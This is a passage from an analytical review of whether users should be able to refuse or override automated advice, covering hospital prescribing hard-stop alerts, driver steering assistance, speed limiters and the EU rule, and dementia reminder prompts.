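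Accounts of the control group differ. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* describes a pop-up warning that clinicians could easily override, and AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) mentions "a less stringent warning". Strom and Schinnar, who worked on the trial, write that a pharmacist phoned these clinicians about the risk of bleeding, which was already the policy. They also write that these clinicians "would have triggered an alert", which implies that no alert appeared. Their account is the most trustworthy, and it means the trial compared an on-screen block with a pharmacist's phone call rather than a hard stop with a soft one.

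### What the stop changed

Strom's team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the same drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of the 194 alerts. In the control group, where the alert would have appeared 148 times, the figure was 13.5%.

Strom and Schinnar report that, after statistical adjustments, the alert made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder the drug. That figure is best read as a reduction in the odds. The share of occasions on which clinicians reordered fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%, which is still a very large effect for an on-screen warning. Only 55 clinicians in the intervention group set off the alert, while caring for 52 patients, so the sample was fairly small. The effect weakened after the first three months, but a gap between the groups remained at the end.

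The ten-minute limit probably made the alert look better than it was. If a pharmacist phoned after half an hour and persuaded a doctor to cancel the order, the cancellation came too late to count. But a doctor who saw the alert and reordered after eleven minutes was counted as having given the desired response.

Some of the recorded failures may have been harmless. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 undesired responses to the alert were repeat orders for warfarin. A clinician who followed the message's instruction to stop the antibiotic and then ordered warfarin again would seem to fit the definition of an undesired response, even though the patient would no longer be taking both drugs.

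### Four patients who waited

In February 2007, about six months into a planned seven, the university's ethics board ended the trial. Strom's team had been checking every month for patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted, and had found four:

- One patient got the antibiotic three days late.
- One critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic that should have been prescribed to prevent an infection.
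- One patient got warfarin a day late.
- One patient got warfarin three days late.

The patients' records showed no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused, and none of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine's press release. But Strom told the *Wall Street Journal* that the alert "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* The records support the narrower claim that the alert put four people in serious danger and they were lucky.

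The four cases should be compared with the 52 patients whose care set off the alert, not with the almost 2,000 clinicians in the trial. About one in thirteen of those patients went without a drug they needed. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* summarises an editorial published with the trial by David Bates, a doctor at a Boston hospital. Bates pointed out that this antibiotic is the best single drug for some serious infections, and judged that patients who needed it faced a greater risk from waiting than from taking it with warfarin.

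The board also had no measured benefit to weigh against the delays, because the trial counted orders rather than cases of bleeding. Strom and Schinnar say that finding out how many patients were harmed would require reviewing the records of those who received both drugs, and that without such a review it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm.

If the alert affected patients in the same proportion as orders, it spared roughly 23 of the 52 patients the dangerous combination, or nearly six for every patient whose treatment it disrupted. It would then do net harm only if going without a needed drug for a few days was, on average, nearly six times as dangerous as taking both drugs. Bates may have been right that waiting was the greater risk for patients who needed the antibiotic, but his comparison does not show whether it was that much greater, or how the risks balanced for other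 patients.

The board had initially been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the trial was fair to patients in the control group, even though they would get the hospitals' normal care. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers monitored it monthly, and that monitoring revealed the delays.

The trial's measure of success could not have revealed them, because a doctor who was blocked from ordering a drug that the patient urgently needed, and never reordered it, had by definition responded as desired. Higher adherence could therefore hide worse decisions, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

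### An alert that only demanded an answer

The same group also tested a gentler design. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, a combination that also raises the risk of bleeding. Between August 2006 and December 2007, they randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts. The control group saw the standard commercial alert, which required no response. The other group saw a customised alert that they had to answer before continuing. The customised alert asked for a "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced by Syfrah (2009).

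Requiring clinicians to respond to the alert did not help. They did not reorder the drug after 25% of the 464 customised alerts and 28% of the 560 standard ones. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The result is therefore compatible with a moderate benefit or a considerable harm, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement like the one from the nearly hard stop.

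Both groups could refuse the advice and carry on without anyone's permission, so this trial isolates only one small part of the burden of refusing, the extra effort of giving a reason. That effort was apparently too slight to make clinicians reconsider. They may also have been so used to clearing alerts that they answered this one without thinking.

The difference between the 57% in the first trial and the 25% in this one suggests that the block had an effect, but the block may not explain all of it. Neither trial randomly assigned clinicians to a block or a demand for a reason, and the two trials involved different drugs. Clinicians may have thought a painkiller less dangerous, or harder to replace, than the antibiotic. This trial also cannot show whether the standard alert was useful, because it had no group without an alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient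 Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that all the studies of alerts requiring no response reported positive results, but none of them was randomised.

### Having to write down a reason

In another setting, asking doctors for a reason did change what they prescribed. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tried to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for illnesses that antibiotics do not help, such as acute bronchitis and influenza. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes the trial and what happened afterwards. It involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and it ran for 18 months. All of the clinicians received education about prescribing guidelines, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one or more of three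 interventions, or to none:

- **Accountable justification:** the software prompted clinicians to write a justification for prescribing an antibiotic.
- **Suggested alternatives:** the software proposed treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates.

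Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group. It fell significantly further with written justifications and with peer comparison, but not with suggested alternatives. The researchers then withdrew all three interventions and followed the clinicians for another year. The table shows the rates of inappropriate prescribing.

| Group | When the interventions ended | A year later |
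|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Without the prompt, the justification group lost much of its advantage, and its rate was no longer significantly lower than the control group's. This suggests that having to write a reason discouraged clinicians at the moment of prescribing more than it changed their view of when antibiotics are appropriate. One explanation, based on McLaughlin and Spiess's model, is that going against the advice has a personal downside for a clinician who expects that someone may later read her reason, and this downside disappears when the prompt is removed.

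Such pressure was probably useful in this trial, because it targeted prescriptions that patients did not need. The same pressure could do harm if it deterred a doctor from prescribing warfarin to a patient at risk of a clot.

Three differences between the trials may explain why demanding a reason worked here but not for warfarin and painkillers. Meeker and colleagues compared clinicians who got a prompt with clinicians who got none, whereas both groups in Strom's trial saw a warning and only one had to answer it. The practices in the antibiotic trial had also volunteered, so their clinicians may have been readier to change. Finally, it is hard to write a convincing reason for treating influenza with an antibiotic, while a hospital patient's pain is an obvious reason to prescribe a painkiller.

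A smaller pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect of any of them on prescriptions for illnesses that do not require antibiotics. The overall rate of these prescriptions dropped from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. All participants had completed an educational module beforehand, and so few inappropriate prescriptions remained that the pilot had little chance of detecting a further effect from the prompts.

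Peer comparison produced the most interesting result for optionality. The emails never interrupted a prescription, and clinicians could make each decision without explaining it. Yet this group ended with the lowest rate and was the only one still significantly better than the control group a year later. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity, and that the effect may have lasted because it did not depend on prompts that clinicians would notice had stopped.

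### Hard stops compared with soft ones

In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider evidence on hard stops. They count an alert as a soft stop if the user must acknowledge it or enter a reason before going on, so the customised painkiller alert would qualify.

Most of the 32 studies in the review reported improvements. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* gives examples including fewer allergic-type reactions to drugs, fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. These results show that hard stops can improve patients' health as well as doctors' orders. But a study that compares a hard stop with no alert cannot show that the block was necessary, because a warning that doctors could dismiss might have worked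 as well.

Only four studies compared the two directly. Three favoured the hard stop, including one in which it saved significantly more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, alerts reminded staff to renew orders for restraining patients. Both kinds of alert worked better than none, and they did not differ in how quickly staff renewed the orders or how many orders they placed.

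None of the four compared how often patients suffered harm under each design, which Strom's ethics board would have needed to know. The main cost of a repeated blood test is money, so a hospital can judge a hard stop on repeat tests largely by how many it prevents. For a drug that some patients urgently need, the number of prevented orders is a poor guide because it includes orders that should have gone through.

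The review also has some evidence of what people do when they cannot refuse. Three of the ten studies that examined users' experience found that users accepted the hard stops poorly. In one, doctors had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a template for clinical notes. They did not record it any more often, and they reported avoiding the template because of the hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In the third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced inaccurate and contradictory records.

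The doctors who avoided the template are the closest match to Floridi and colleagues' worry that people will abandon software that intrudes too much. They could not refuse one demand and keep using the rest of the tool, so they stopped using it altogether. False entries may be worse, because the user appears to comply and any later advice based on those entries will be wrong. Neither case proves that a soft stop would have prevented the problem, since these studies did not randomly assign users to one. Other hospitals reported that users accepted hard stops well when the hospital had involved them in the design, revised the alerts quickly after complaints, or used hard stops rarely.

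### When the prescriber does nothing

Strom thought the delays in his trial probably happened because clinicians got distracted in the middle of an order and never phoned the pharmacy. With the nearly hard stop, this lapse left the patient without one of the drugs. In the control group, if the doctor did nothing more, the order stood and the patient received both drugs, unless the pharmacist's call changed the doctor's mind. The two designs therefore protect against different mistakes, and the choice between them depends on how many patients are exceptions and how badly those patients fare without the drug.

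Strom told Reuters Health that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly. His example of a suitable use was blocking an order to give a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. It is hard to imagine an exception in that case, so a doctor who forgets to pursue the order does no harm. But the hospitals knew in advance that some patients would need both warfarin and the antibiotic.

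The designers had allowed for one such group by letting clinicians enter *Pneumocystis* prevention as a reason. This made the advice easy to refuse, but only for the exception they had foreseen. Everyone else depended on a busy doctor remembering to phone. Strom suggested that a simpler process might reduce the delays. The software could, for example, send each blocked order straight to a pharmacist, who would phone the doctor, as pharmacists already did for the control group. The order would still wait for a second opinion, but it would not be lost if the doctor forgot about it. Neither of Strom's trials tested such an arrangement, and it could fail if pharmacists received so many blocked orders that they began to approve them without much thought.

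## Driver studies: steering assistance and speed limiters that can be overridden

Unlike hospital doctors, drivers can usually switch off an assistant that annoys them, so cars provide better evidence on whether a right to refuse keeps people using a system. Cars also offer the closest thing to a direct test of this, because some makers' steering assistance stays on when the driver steers against it, while other makers' switches off.

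In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compared the two designs in an online survey of 1,260 American car owners. They ran the survey for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

### Steering within the lane

All of the owners regularly used partial automation, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver stays responsible and has to watch the road. Suppose she is about to overtake a lorry and wants to give it more room, so she steers towards the far side of her own lane. She has refused the system's choice of position, but she may still want its help with staying in the lane. At the time of the survey, the four makers' systems responded differently:

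- Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept the lane centring on while she steered.
- Tesla's Autopilot stopped the lane centring, and she had to turn it on again.
- General Motors' (GM's) Super Cruise stopped it too, but could resume by itself once she had brought the car back to the centre of the lane and stopped steering.

Mueller and colleagues call the Ford and Nissan design cooperative steering. This design offers optionality in the strong sense, at least for small changes of lane position. Tesla's design is close to comply-or-leave. GM's system resumed steering only after the driver had returned to the position she had refused, and sometimes after a delay, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024).

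The pedals worked the same way in all four makes. Pressing the accelerator overrode the system until the driver let go, while pressing the brake switched it off until the driver turned it back on. So even the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on after some refusals but not others.

### What the owners watched

The owners first saw a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other, and answered a question about how their own system would respond. They then watched three short films of a car of their own make travelling in the left lane of a Virginia motorway with its system on:

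- In the baseline film, the road was clear and nothing happened.
- In the uncomfortable film, the car overtook a pickup and trailer whose wheels were running along the nearest lane line.
- In the hazardous film, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane several times before the car overtook them.

After each film, the owners said whether they would steer, how many hands they would have on the wheel, and what they would do in the same situation without the system.

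Mueller and colleagues analysed the answers with six logistic regressions, one for each combination of the three films and two outcomes (steering to one side of the lane and having no hands on the wheel). A logistic regression estimates how much one factor, here the system's design, changes the odds of a yes-or-no answer when other factors are held fixed. The steering models held fixed what each person would do without the system, and the hands models held fixed how often the person drove hands-free in general.

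Odds ratios exaggerate differences when an answer is common, so Mueller and colleagues converted them:

relative likelihood = OR ÷ [(1 − P₀) + (P₀ × OR)]

OR is the odds ratio, and P₀ is the share of people who gave the answer among owners of systems that switch off. If P₀ is 30% and the other owners' odds are 1.4 times as high, the relative likelihood is 1.4 ÷ 1.12, or 1.25, so the other owners are 25% more likely to give the answer.

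The table compares Ford and Nissan owners with Tesla and GM owners. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Film | Would steer to one side | Would have no hands on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36% more likely (3% to 77% more) | 3% less likely (34% less to 41% more) |
| Uncomfortable | 26% more likely (8% to 45% more) | 40% less likely (9% to 61% less) |
| Hazardous | 29% more likely (12% to 46% more) | 48% less likely (22% to 67% less) |

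The differences of 40% and 48% are small in absolute terms, because few people in any group would have driven past the pickup with no hands on the wheel. In the hazardous film, about 10% of Tesla and GM owners said they would, compared with about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners, a gap of roughly 30 people in a survey of 1,260. The difference could still matter on real roads. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers who already had their hands on the wheel responded sooner and made smaller corrections.

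### Two designs and four makes

IIHS's president, David Harkey, took the results to suggest that "small differences in system design can nudge drivers toward safer habits". But the survey recorded what people said they would do, not their habits. The owners had also chosen their own cars, so people who already liked to steer may have bought Fords and Nissans.

The answers about driving without the system help to check this. The next table shows the percentage of each make's owners who would steer to one side of the lane, first without the system and then with it.

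| Make | Baseline | Uncomfortable | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 16 → 11 | 46 → 27 | 48 → 33 |
| GM | 19 → 16 | 50 → 33 | 45 → 33 |
| Ford | 27 → 22 | 40 → 39 | 43 → 44 |
| Nissan | 29 → 22 | 56 → 37 | 54 → 41 |

On a clear road without assistance, Ford and Nissan owners were already more inclined to steer to one side. Switching the system on reduced this tendency by a few points for every make. Most of the raw gap in the baseline film therefore probably comes from the drivers.

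In the films with the pickup, turning the system on hardly changed what Ford owners would do, as one would hope with a system that lets the driver steer. But Nissan's system also stayed on when the driver steered, and its owners became less willing to steer by about as much as Tesla and GM owners did. The comparison is rough because the questions with and without the system offered slightly different answer choices. Still, if the design were the main cause, Nissan owners should have resembled Ford owners more closely. With only two makes for each design, the regressions cannot separate the effect of cooperative steering from other distinctive features of Ford's system or its buyers.

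The answers about hands fit the design explanation better. Between the baseline and hazardous films, the share who said they would have no hands on the wheel fell from 11% to 7% among Ford owners and from 4% to 3% among Nissan owners. It rose from 7% to 9% among Tesla owners and from 9% to 11% among GM owners. Ford's and GM's systems allowed hands-free driving on some roads and the other two did not, so this feature is unlikely to explain why the share fell for Ford and Nissan but rose for Tesla and GM. However, each of these changes involves only about three to thirteen people.

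Owners' beliefs about their systems also make it harder to attribute the difference to the design. Most owners in all four groups believed that their system stayed on while they steered, and only a small minority thought that it switched off completely. A Tesla owner who believes that the assistance stays on while she steers can't be keeping her hands off the wheel to avoid ending it.

Mueller suggests that the influence is implicit. She thinks having to reactivate a system repeatedly is a nuisance that may make drivers less willing to intervene. People do form habits they cannot explain, so she may be right. But her explanation requires that drivers reactivated their systems often enough to be put off steering, without noticing that steering switched the systems off. The Tesla owners had had their cars for 21 months on average. Randomly assigning drivers to two versions of the same car would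 settle the matter much better than another survey of owners.

### Who is steering?

The main argument for switching lane centring off when the driver steers is that it avoids mode confusion, in which a driver mistakes one operating state of a system for another. If the system stays on, she may be unsure how much of the steering is hers, or she may think it is off and be unprepared when it moves the wheel. Complete handover is simpler because either the driver or the software is steering.

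That rule only helps drivers who know it, and most of the Tesla and GM owners did not. A Tesla owner might move over to pass a lorry and then relax her grip, expecting the car to return to the middle of its lane. But the lane centring is off, so nobody is steering. In this case, a design meant to prevent mode confusion could cause it. GM's version might be even harder to follow, since the assistance resumes by itself under some conditions but not others.

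The survey does not show how often drivers make this mistake in traffic, where the dashboard displays whether the system is on. The owners also misunderstood other features, so their answers may partly reflect a vague idea of how the systems work. For example, 45% of Tesla owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although their system required hands on the wheel. 59% of GM owners thought their system was not designed for extended hands-free driving, although it was.

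A system that stays on can still be hard to refuse. Some systems resist the driver's steering so strongly that people complain about fighting them. Mueller and colleagues describe one remedy, in which the resistance starts high and fades quickly as the driver keeps turning the wheel. Their survey did not measure resistance, so it can't show how hard it was to refuse the system in each make.

Owners were more likely to say they liked how their system responded to steering if they thought the assistance continued, or came back immediately, than if they thought it switched off. This preference for a system that stays on was based on what owners believed about their cars, whether or not they were right. Only 13% to 18% of each group preferred to be involved in the steering, and about two thirds or more preferred to let the system handle things, so the preference did not come from a wish to steer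 more.

### Overriding a system and switching it off

The survey results are mixed on whether optional assistance keeps people using a system. About 40% of Ford and Nissan owners used their systems on every drive, compared with 30% of Tesla owners and 27% of GM owners. But the share who said they would buy or lease another car with the same system was slightly higher among Tesla (92%) and GM (91%) owners than among Nissan (90%) and Ford (85%) owners. Neither comparison is a good test, because Mueller and colleagues excluded people who rarely or never used their systems, including anyone who had given up in frustration.

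MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) collected almost 13,500 survey responses in Europe for the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations. Of the drivers surveyed, 30.7% switched off their lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back when it drifts towards the edge of the lane. Only 12.8% switched off adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the car ahead.

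This complicates a simple version of the argument for optionality, because drivers were more than twice as likely to switch off the assistant that stayed available after a refusal. Mueller and colleagues note that features for keeping a car in its lane commonly stay on when the driver steers, whereas braking usually cancels adaptive cruise control until the driver turns it back on.

The most likely reason drivers switch off lane keeping more often than adaptive cruise control is that they find its interventions worse. Drivers complained that lane keeping was imprecise and intervened when they did not want it to, and their average trust in it was 2.80, compared with 3.76 for adaptive cruise control. They were especially dissatisfied with it on country roads and in bad weather, where MdynamiX expects the greatest safety gains. Drivers also choose when to start cruise control, so they have less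 need to switch it off. Letting people refuse single interventions may help to keep them using a system, but apparently not if they want to refuse too many.

Professional drivers report a similar pattern. *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), published by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, describes a German survey of more than 500 lorry drivers. The survey found that 56% turned off lane keeping, but only 5% turned off the emergency brake assistant. Some drivers do disable their emergency brakes, as Herrmann worries, but they seem to be a small minority.

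### A speed limiter with an override

Intelligent speed assistance compares a car's speed with the road's speed limit. Carsten's *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits* distinguishes three versions. An advisory system warns the driver when she is speeding, a voluntary system keeps the car within the limit unless she deliberately overrides it, and a mandatory system makes speeding impossible.

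The longest record of an overridable speed limiter in this section comes from British field trials between 2004 and 2006. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, analysed the driving of 79 people in and around Leeds and Leicestershire. Each drove a car fitted with the limiter for six months, with the limiter off for the first month, on for the next four and off for the last.

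A computer in the boot found the speed limit from the car's position and a digital map. As the car approached the limit, it reduced the signal from the accelerator pedal, and it applied the brake if the car went more than 2% over. The driver could override the limiter by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The limiter came back on when the driver pressed a green button or slowed to below the limit. A separate emergency button disabled it for the rest of the journey, but drivers were supposed to use this only if the equipment failed.

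This arrangement separates overriding the limiter from disengaging it. The limiter's return depends on what the driver does, whereas MCAS reactivated after a fixed pause.

The table shows the speed, in miles per hour, that drivers stayed at or below for 85% of the distance on each kind of road. The figures for the months with the limiter include the distance people drove while overriding it.

| Speed limit | Before | With the limiter | After | Share of distance overridden |
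|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 34.7 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 43.4 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 52.8 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 56.3 | 55.7 | 56.0 | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 78.0 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 16.3% |

The limiter reduced high speeds on every kind of road except those with a 60 mph limit, where bends and traffic already kept most drivers below 60. Average speeds fell less. On 70 mph roads, for example, the average fell from 67.1 to 64.1 mph. Lai and Carsten, in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*, also report that speeds varied less with the limiter, which they regard as promising for reducing accidents.

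When the limiter was switched off for the last month, drivers largely returned to their old speeds. It had slowed them only while it was working, so it mattered that overriding it did not turn it off permanently.

### Who overrode the limiter

Men overrode the limiter more than women did, younger drivers more than older ones, and people who had said they intended to speed more than people who had not. Lai and colleagues conclude that the drivers who most need the system tend to use it least. Council and company employees overrode it less than private motorists on 30 mph roads but more on 70 mph roads, perhaps because they had learned to take speed limits seriously in towns but not on motorways.

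It is harder to judge whether the drivers were right to override than it was for the patrollers who faced a lake. Drivers who overrode the limiter usually broke the law. However, participants felt less safe with the limiter when overtaking or driving in fast traffic, and speeding up briefly to finish overtaking may sometimes be safer. This defence is weaker on urban roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are most at risk and where participants still overrode the limiter for about 8% of the distance.

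Lai and colleagues also counted instances of sudden, severe braking, which often mean a driver has narrowly avoided a collision. They recorded 22 in about 340,000 km of driving during the months with the limiter, and 21 in about 211,000 km during the months without it. The rate was about a third lower with the limiter, but the counts are so small that chance could easily explain the difference.

Drivers overrode the limiter more often as they gained experience, and Lai and colleagues found no point at which the increase consistently levelled off. At the same time, drivers' satisfaction with the limiter generally improved after an early dip. They also felt more able to disengage it, probably because they had discovered how easy this was.

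More refusals and greater satisfaction could mean that drivers had learned to override the limiter where it got in their way and accept it elsewhere, or equally that they were content with a limiter that let them speed whenever they liked. By the end of the four months, participants were less inclined to believe that speeding would get them there sooner, but more inclined to say that it would make them feel good. The second change may be mild reactance.

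The trials cannot show whether the override kept people using the limiter, because participants had agreed to drive with it and every limiter had an override. Of the participants, 54% said they would have the limiter installed in their own cars if its use was voluntary, and 56% approved of making all drivers use it.

### What a compulsory limiter would add

The British trials did not include an advisory or a compulsory version, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much speeding a compulsory limiter could have prevented. On 70 mph roads, drivers with the limiter on exceeded the speed limit for 24.5% of the distance and overrode the limiter for 16.3%. Removing the override could therefore have eliminated up to two thirds of this speeding.

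On 30 mph roads, drivers were over the limit for 35.0% of the distance but overrode the limiter for only 8.1%. Most of the remaining speeding was slight and happened because the designers had allowed some tolerance so that cars could reach the limit uphill. Tighter settings would probably have reduced it more than a ban on overriding. Like the hospital hard stops, a compulsory limiter would also block the occasional person with a good reason to refuse.

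ETSC claims that systems that cut engine power at the speed limit could reduce deaths by 20%, according to RAC's *Mandatory speed limiters set for UK cars ‘can be overridden’*. ETSC is a road-safety group that was campaigning for these systems, so it is not a neutral source, and the benefit depends on how many drivers leave them on. A driver can ignore an audible warning without touching anything, but she still has to listen to it. ETSC says that these warnings annoy drivers, who are then more likely to switch them off. If so, the version that is easiest to refuse may not be the one that people keep.

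### The EU's rule

The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how it must work. Manufacturers can choose a flashing light with a sound, a flashing light with a signal through the accelerator pedal, the pedal signal alone, or a limiter that holds the car's speed down. With any of these, the driver must have two ways to refuse.

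The driver can override a limiter by a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator harder, but manufacturers may not require her to push the pedal all the way to the floor. The limiter then pauses until the car's speed falls to the limit, the limit drops, or she has kept her foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds. She can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car, so the disengagement is temporary, much like the interruptions that Herrmann proposes.

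The regulation also restricts warnings to a driver who ignores them. A sound can last no longer than five seconds, and the system may warn her again only after something has changed, for example if she has slowed below the speed limit and sped up again, or if the limit has dropped. This should slow habituation, although a driver whose speed hovers around the limit could still hear many warnings.

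She will sometimes be right to ignore them. To be approved, a system must identify the correct limit over at least 90% of a test route and at least 80% on each type of road. On a 400 km test, it could be wrong for 40 km and still pass. If it mistakes a 50 km/h road for a 30 km/h road, the limiter will come back on whenever she slows below 30, and she will have to override it again each time. Its return depends on her speed, and her overrides don't count as evidence that the limit is wrong.

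When the regulation was still a draft, ETSC argued that switching the system off should take a sequence of actions, so that drivers would not confuse it with a temporary override. This would have made switching off more trouble than overriding the system once. The final text sets no minimum number of actions for switching off, and requires only that switching back on take no more actions than switching off. A driver who dislikes the system and makes two journeys a day has to switch it off for each one, about 700 times a year. She may eventually give up and leave it on, or switching it off may become as automatic as fastening a seat belt.

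The regulation also required manufacturers to report how far people drive with the system on and off, and how far they drive while observing or overriding the limit. The Commission was to receive these figures every six months from July 2024 and assess the different kinds of feedback by the end of 2025. Because the figures separate overriding from switching off, they could help test the effect of optionality by showing whether drivers who can easily override a limiter switch it off less often than drivers who hear a beep.

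The surveys are less precise. FIA Region I, the FIA's European branch, reports that many drivers in the MdynamiX survey considered speed assistance less reliable than adaptive cruise control and used it less often. Among the German lorry drivers, 16% switched off speed assistance, compared with 56% who switched off lane keeping. This may be partly because lorries already have a fixed top speed. The EU rule suspends speed warnings when a lorry is close to that speed, unless a road sign sets the limit, so lorry drivers probably receive fewer warnings that they would want to refuse.

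## Studies over time: whether people who ignore advice accept it later

To learn whether people who refuse advice accept it later, researchers have to follow the same people through many pieces of advice. The reminder system that Floridi and colleagues present as a good example gives advice repeatedly. *Interactive activity recognition and prompting to assist people with cognitive disabilities* (Chu, Song and colleagues, 2012) describes this system, which was designed for people with conditions such as dementia, who may forget to start a task or to return to it after an interruption.

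A caregiver typically enters the day's tasks, such as breakfast and medicine, and the times when each can start. The system then works as follows:

1. The user wears a bracelet that detects electronic tags on household objects, and motion sensors track where she is. The software uses these signals to estimate how likely each activity is.
2. If it cannot tell what she is doing, it asks her, but only when the answer would change its next action.
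3. It chooses when to prompt her by comparing the chance that she will start the task by herself with the risk that she will miss it.
4. It records how long she took to start and adjusts the timing of later prompts.

For the third step, the software calculates the expected value of a prompt at a given moment:

P₁R₁ + (1 − P₁)(P₂R₁ + (1 − P₂)R₂ − c)

P₁ is the chance that she has started by then, and P₂ is the chance that she will respond to the prompt before the deadline. R₁ is the value of a task she starts, R₂ is the value of one she misses, and c is the penalty for interrupting her. In their simulations, Chu and colleagues gave 10 points for a completed task and deducted 10 for a missed task and 2 for a prompt.

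Suppose a user has 30 minutes to start taking her medicine. Without a prompt, she starts within 10 minutes on 10% of days and within 25 minutes on 40%. If she responds to 95% of prompts within 20 minutes and 90% within five, a prompt at minute 25 is worth 7.6 points and one at minute 10 is worth 7.3, so the system should wait until minute 25. If she responds to only 70% within 20 minutes and 30% within five, the later prompt is worth 0.4 points and the earlier one 2.8, so the system should prompt her at minute 10.

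Someone who often ignores prompts will therefore tend to get them sooner. This makes sense if she is slow to respond, but less so if she doesn't want to do the task. The model has no separate category for a user who understood the prompt and decided not to follow it.

### When a returning prompt becomes pressure

Floridi and colleagues call the prompts "partially optional" because a user who declines one gets the same prompt again later. They also write that the system is not designed to coerce patients, who are free not to interact with it. As an example of a useful routine, Chu and colleagues describe repeating a prompt every five minutes until the user responds, perhaps with more detailed instructions each time.

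Users may give in to advice they have refused if the system keeps repeating it. If a user has a 20% chance of giving in at each prompt, independently of the others, she has an 89% chance of giving in within ten prompts. At five-minute intervals, ten prompts take 45 minutes. A record of completed tasks would show that she accepted the advice, even if she had refused it nine times first.

Some repetition is justified for these users, since a person with memory loss may forget a prompt a minute later. But she may also forget that she has already refused, or be unable to explain why. The sensors show only that she hasn't started the task. A reasonable design would limit the number of repeats, let her end them with a clear "no", and reserve longer series for tasks such as taking essential medicine. EU rules already limit repeated speed warnings in cars in a similar way.

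The case for calling the system non-coercive is also weaker than Floridi and colleagues suggest. Users could ignore a prompt but had no setting to turn off all prompts, which Chu and colleagues list as a possible future improvement.

They worried more about the effect of too much prompting than about patients rejecting the technology. People may come to depend on prompts and no longer start tasks by themselves. They may also deliberately ignore prompts to regain a sense of control, which resembles reactance. Care staff and special-education teachers therefore often give the least help that works and gradually withdraw it.

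Chu and colleagues did not test how people refuse, since they used simulated users and two student volunteers who were told to do exactly as the system instructed. The system gave the students 20 prompts. The one incorrect prompt told a participant to go back to breakfast after the meal was over, because the sensors had missed the use of a spoon. The same mistake with medicine could lead a confused patient to take a second dose, especially if the system repeated the prompt. Here, as with the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX, the software should treat a refusal as evidence that its information may be wrong.

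### Randomising each prompt

An ordinary trial, which gives an app to one group and not to another, can show whether the app works but not whether its fiftieth prompt does. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) presents a design that can, and *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. Researchers choose moments when a prompt might be useful. At each one, the software randomly either sends a prompt or does not, then measures what the person does shortly afterwards. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times for the same person, skipping moments when a prompt would be unsafe, such as when the person is driving.

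Researchers used this design to test HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. In the first trial, 44 adults took part and 37 completed the six weeks. Seewald, Smith and colleagues (2018) explain in *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* that five times a day, the app had a 60% chance of sending a suggestion suited to the person's location, the time and the weather. Some suggestions were for a short walk, and others were only for a brief break from sitting.

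A suggestion stayed on the phone's lock screen for up to 30 minutes. The participant could ignore it, rate it with a thumbs up or down, or turn suggestions off for up to 12 hours. The app also kept a library of earlier suggestions, so someone who was too busy for a walk at lunch could look up the suggestion in the evening.

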